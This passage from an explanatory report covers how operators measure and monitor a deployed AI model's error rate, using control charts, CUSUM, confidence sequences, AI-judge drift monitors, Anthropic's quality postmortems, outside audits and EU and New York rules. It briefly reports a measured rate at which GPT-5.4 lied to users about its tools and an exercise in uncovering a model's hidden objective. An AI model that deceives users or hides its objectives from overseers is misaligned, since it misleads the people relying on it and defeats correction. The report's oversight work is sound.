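Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power). The result is about 3,800 answers in each period. With its usual 2,000 a month, the operator would miss the rise almost half the time. If the rate was stable over the past year, the operator can compare the new month with all 24,000 of last year's audited answers and needs only about 2,400 new ones.

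Frequent testing causes false alarms. If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level still signals a change one time in 20. An operator that runs an independent test every week for a year has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm. It could divide the 5% risk among the 52 tests, but each comparison would then need about 8,400 answers per period instead of 3,800.

### Control charts

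Factories handle repeated checks with control charts, which plot the number of errors in each period against two limits, usually three standard errors above and below the normal level. For monthly samples of 2,000 answers and a normal error rate of 2%, the operator should investigate any month with 59 or more errors, or 21 or fewer. A very low count may mean the auditors have become careless.

While the true rate stays at 2%, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 300 months. If the rate rises to 3%, the chart has a 57% chance of signalling each month, so the operator waits a little under two months on average. Statisticians call these average run lengths. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes the usual way to choose between charts, which is to set the same average time between false alarms for each and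 prefer the one that detects real changes soonest.

The simple chart is slow to detect small changes. If the rate rises only to 2.5%, it takes about nine months on average, because it judges each month separately. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 40 − 5)

Here xₜ is the number of errors in month t, 40 is the normal number, and the allowance of 5 stops chance variation from accumulating. At an error rate of 2.5%, the auditors find 50 errors a month on average, so the sum grows by about 5 a month. An operator that investigates when the sum exceeds 20 notices the change after about five months, and false alarms are no more common than with the simple chart.

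*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) likewise recommends CUSUM for detecting subtle, gradual changes. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applies it to each group of patients separately, so that the overall average doesn't hide a decline in the model's sensitivity for a small group.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the operator fixes the sample size in advance. If the operator computes a new interval after every few answers and stops when it likes the result, the chance that the interval misses the true value exceeds 5%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each time the operator might look, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) develops versions that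 need no planned sample size and remain valid whatever the reason for stopping.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a way to build a confidence sequence using the same kind of bets as adaptive auditing. Each possible error rate has a separate imaginary bet against it, with a starting stake of 1. The stake against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. At any moment, the interval consists of all the rates whose stakes are below 20.

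For 40 errors in 2,000 answers, an ordinary confidence interval is 1.5% to 2.7%. A confidence sequence tuned for error rates near 2% gives about 1.2% to 3.1%, which is roughly 50% wider. Howard and colleagues found that their intervals could stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes. But a simple formula from their paper, adapted to right-or-wrong labels, gives a margin of 4.6 percentage points here, because it allows for the variance of a system that is wrong half the time. An operator whose system has a low error rate needs a formula that adapts to the variance in its data.

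In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) use confidence sequences to decide when to raise an alarm. They argue that operators should ignore harmless changes in usage, such as a new topic that the system handles well. Their method raises an alarm only when the lower limit for the current error rate exceeds the upper limit for the old one by more than an agreed tolerance.

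Suppose last year's audits put the assistant's error rate at 2%, with an upper limit of 2.2%, and the operator will tolerate another half a percentage point. The operator raises an alarm once the lower limit on the error rate for new answers passes 2.7%. If the rate has jumped to 4%, triggering the alarm takes roughly 2,000 answers. If the rate has risen only to 2.5%, the operator is unlikely ever to raise an alarm, as intended.

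An average over all answers since January reacts slowly to a fault that began in June, because it includes five months of good answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe starting a new test at each point in time and raising an alarm when any of the tests signals. This method eventually raises false alarms, as a control chart does, but the operator controls how far apart they are.

### Has the system changed, or have the auditors?

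If auditors find 2% of answers wrong in January and 3% in June, the operator can check whether the auditing has changed by having them judge January's answers again. The operator mixes the old answers into the June queue without marking them, and the auditors judge them by the facts as they stood in January. Because the old answers are fixed, changes in the assistant or its users can't explain a different result, so it must come from the auditors or their rule.

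Suppose they re-label all 2,000 answers from January. They now fail 22 answers that they had passed and pass 4 that they had failed, so the number of wrong answers rises from 40 to 58. The stricter marking accounts for 0.9 points of the one-point rise, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.4 points. The interval is about half as wide as it would be with two separate samples, because only the 26 changed verdicts contribute random error.

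If the auditors haven't changed, the operator can have the current version answer January's questions. A higher error rate on those questions than in January suggests that the system has become less accurate, while an unchanged rate suggests that users are now asking different questions.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) automates the re-labelling for AI judges. A strong AI judge scores a sample of a product's outputs. At every fifth output in the stream, it also rescores one of 200 old outputs that people have rated. If its scores on the old outputs move away from the human ratings, a monitor reports that the judge has changed. The monitor uses bets like those behind confidence sequences, so it can check after every score.

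Li first replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, as might happen when a supplier updates a model without notice. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and never attributed it to the product. Its avoidance of that error is weaker evidence of accuracy because the new judge was more lenient, and the monitor treats only falling scores as a sign of a worse product. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, since it made the product appear to get worse. With the best settings, the monitor attributed the apparent decline to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second.

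These results required a lot of rescoring. With 50 old outputs, one rescored for every 20 in the stream, the monitor detected the new model in only 7% of runs. A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every score. In runs on the first dataset where nothing had changed, this gave a false alarm 75% of the time, compared with 3% for Li's monitor.

Human auditors, unlike an AI judge without memory, may remember old answers, so the operator should rotate the auditors. It should also include known errors from earlier audits to check whether the auditors have started to miss more.

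### What Anthropic's tests missed in 2025 and 2026

In early August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and at the worst hour two days later it affected 16%.
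- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- Also from 25 August, a new way of choosing words exposed a hidden bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The first fault affected some users more than others, which wasn't visible in the averages. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one request go to the wrong servers, and later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too.

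User reports revealed the problem slowly. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in complaints. Because the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine change. Later, reports about an older model, Opus 3, helped Anthropic conclude that the third fault probably affected it too.

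Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

A larger random audit would hardly have helped at the start. Suppose the same fault hit 0.8% of the assistant's answers and raised their error rate from 2% to 12%. The overall rate would rise by 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 490,000 answers in each period. But if the log recorded which servers produced each answer, auditors could probably see the difference by comparing about 100 answers from each group of servers. Recording the server, model version and prompt with each answer takes little effort, and it also makes it possible to investigate a complaint without reading anyone else's conversation.

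Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It also promised tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

A similar failure followed within seven months. On 14 April 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints about Claude's performance. Nine days later, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic attributed the problems to three product changes. In March, it had reduced how long the model thinks by default. Later that month, a bug in a cost-saving feature deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. In April, a new instruction to keep answers short made Claude's code worse.

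Once again, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. An evaluation that starts a new session for each task would never trigger a bug that requires an hour's pause. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation showed a 3% drop. Drops of that size are hard to detect because an evaluator needs about 2,900 separate tasks for each version to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% with 80% power.

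Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version. These steps are sensible, but most of them test the product before or during release. Neither postmortem gives an error rate from before, during or after the problems. The shares of affected requests aren't error rates, because a request could go to the wrong server and still get a good answer.

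### What an error-rate report should contain

To interpret an error rate, a reader needs to know how the operator measured it. This requires at least nine items, shown here with invented entries for the assistant.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Wrong by the written rule of 1 May 2026, with refusals counted separately |
| Unit | One answer |
| Frame and exclusions | May's log without private chats, business accounts and uploaded files, which leaves 70% of answers |
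| Dates and version | 1 to 31 May 2026, version 4.2, same instructions and tools all month |
| Sampling method | Simple random sample of 2,000 answers |
| Who labelled | Two auditors from outside the product team, and a third for disagreements |
| Agreement | Both auditors marked 26 answers as wrong, and one of the two marked another 51 |
| Interval | 36 answers wrong, or 1.8% (95% interval 1.3% to 2.5%) |
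| Corrections | 2.0% (1.4% to 2.7%) after adjusting for a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.97% |

The operator should publish the uncorrected rate next to the corrected one, so that a reader who doubts the adjustment can redo it. The report should also state that the corrected interval in the table treats sensitivity and specificity as exactly known. If the labelling rule has changed since the last report, the operator should re-label some old answers under the new rule and report the result.

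OpenAI's figure for how often GPT-5.4 lied to users about its tools, 206.8 per 100,000 replies, meets much of this standard. Williams and colleagues name the model and the unit, describe the excluded traffic, and say that the data for all four models come from between August 2025 and March 2026 and that GPT-5 did the labelling. The figure lacks a correction for GPT-5's mistakes. Williams and colleagues state that their rates are the output of the labelling procedure, which they call validated but possibly imperfect.

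The correction could be large. If GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% for this kind of lie, the true rate would be about 119 per 100,000, a little more than half the published figure. Williams and colleagues suggest including forecasts and later checks in system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Developers should report the judge's measured error rates for each category alongside those forecasts and checks.

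### Who can check the figure

Readers have to trust the company even when its report is complete, because the company that publishes the rate also holds the log, chooses the exclusions and pays the auditors. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance checks, given so many past failures. Outsiders usually don't have the conversations or the labels, and the company often can't publish them because logs may contain personal data that it can't legally share without consent.

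Access affects what auditors can find. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team that had no samples failed.

One solution is to give an outside auditor access to the log under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor should choose the random sample herself and check that the log is complete. Otherwise the company could leave out the system's worst answers. The agreement should let her publish the error rate and her method without the company's approval, but require her to keep the conversations secret.

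An outside reviewer can check an audit without repeating all of it. Suppose the operator's auditors marked 40 of 2,000 answers as wrong, and the operator published an error rate of 2%. The reviewer re-labels a random 400 of the 1,960 answers that the auditors passed and finds 8 errors. If her verdicts are right and the original 40 were all real errors, the true rate is about 4%, with an interval of 3.0% to 5.8%, so 400 checks are enough to show that the published rate is too low.

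An outside audit under contract often happens only once, as one workshop participant complained, and its result goes out of date like any other. An evaluator embedded in the company has continuous access, so she can see a routine server change on the day it happens, ask engineers about it and request a new sample. But she depends on the company for access and works every day with the people she is checking, which may make her reluctant to publish bad news. A fixed term, payment from someone other than the company and a right to report to a regulator would reduce that risk.

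Anyone can re-label the public conversations in WildChat and dispute the verdicts, but those conversations come from other models and other years. The EU's platform reports cover the companies' own systems, but outsiders can't inspect the decisions behind the accuracy figures. Public data is therefore most useful for checking a judge or a written rule, and only someone with access to the log can measure the error rate itself.

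### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to monitor them after they go on the market. A provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It must also write a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks.

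The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under Article 72, the provider does the monitoring itself and chooses the method. The article doesn't require a random sample, a confidence interval or a published error rate. A company could probably base its plan mostly on complaints, which miss the errors that nobody reports.

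New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires independent audits of software that screens job candidates, but the audits test for bias rather than measure error rates. Employers may use the software only if it has been audited within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the software, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

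The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For example, if it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law doesn't require the auditor to check whether the software chose the right people. A program that picked candidates at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample, even if it rejected many good applicants.
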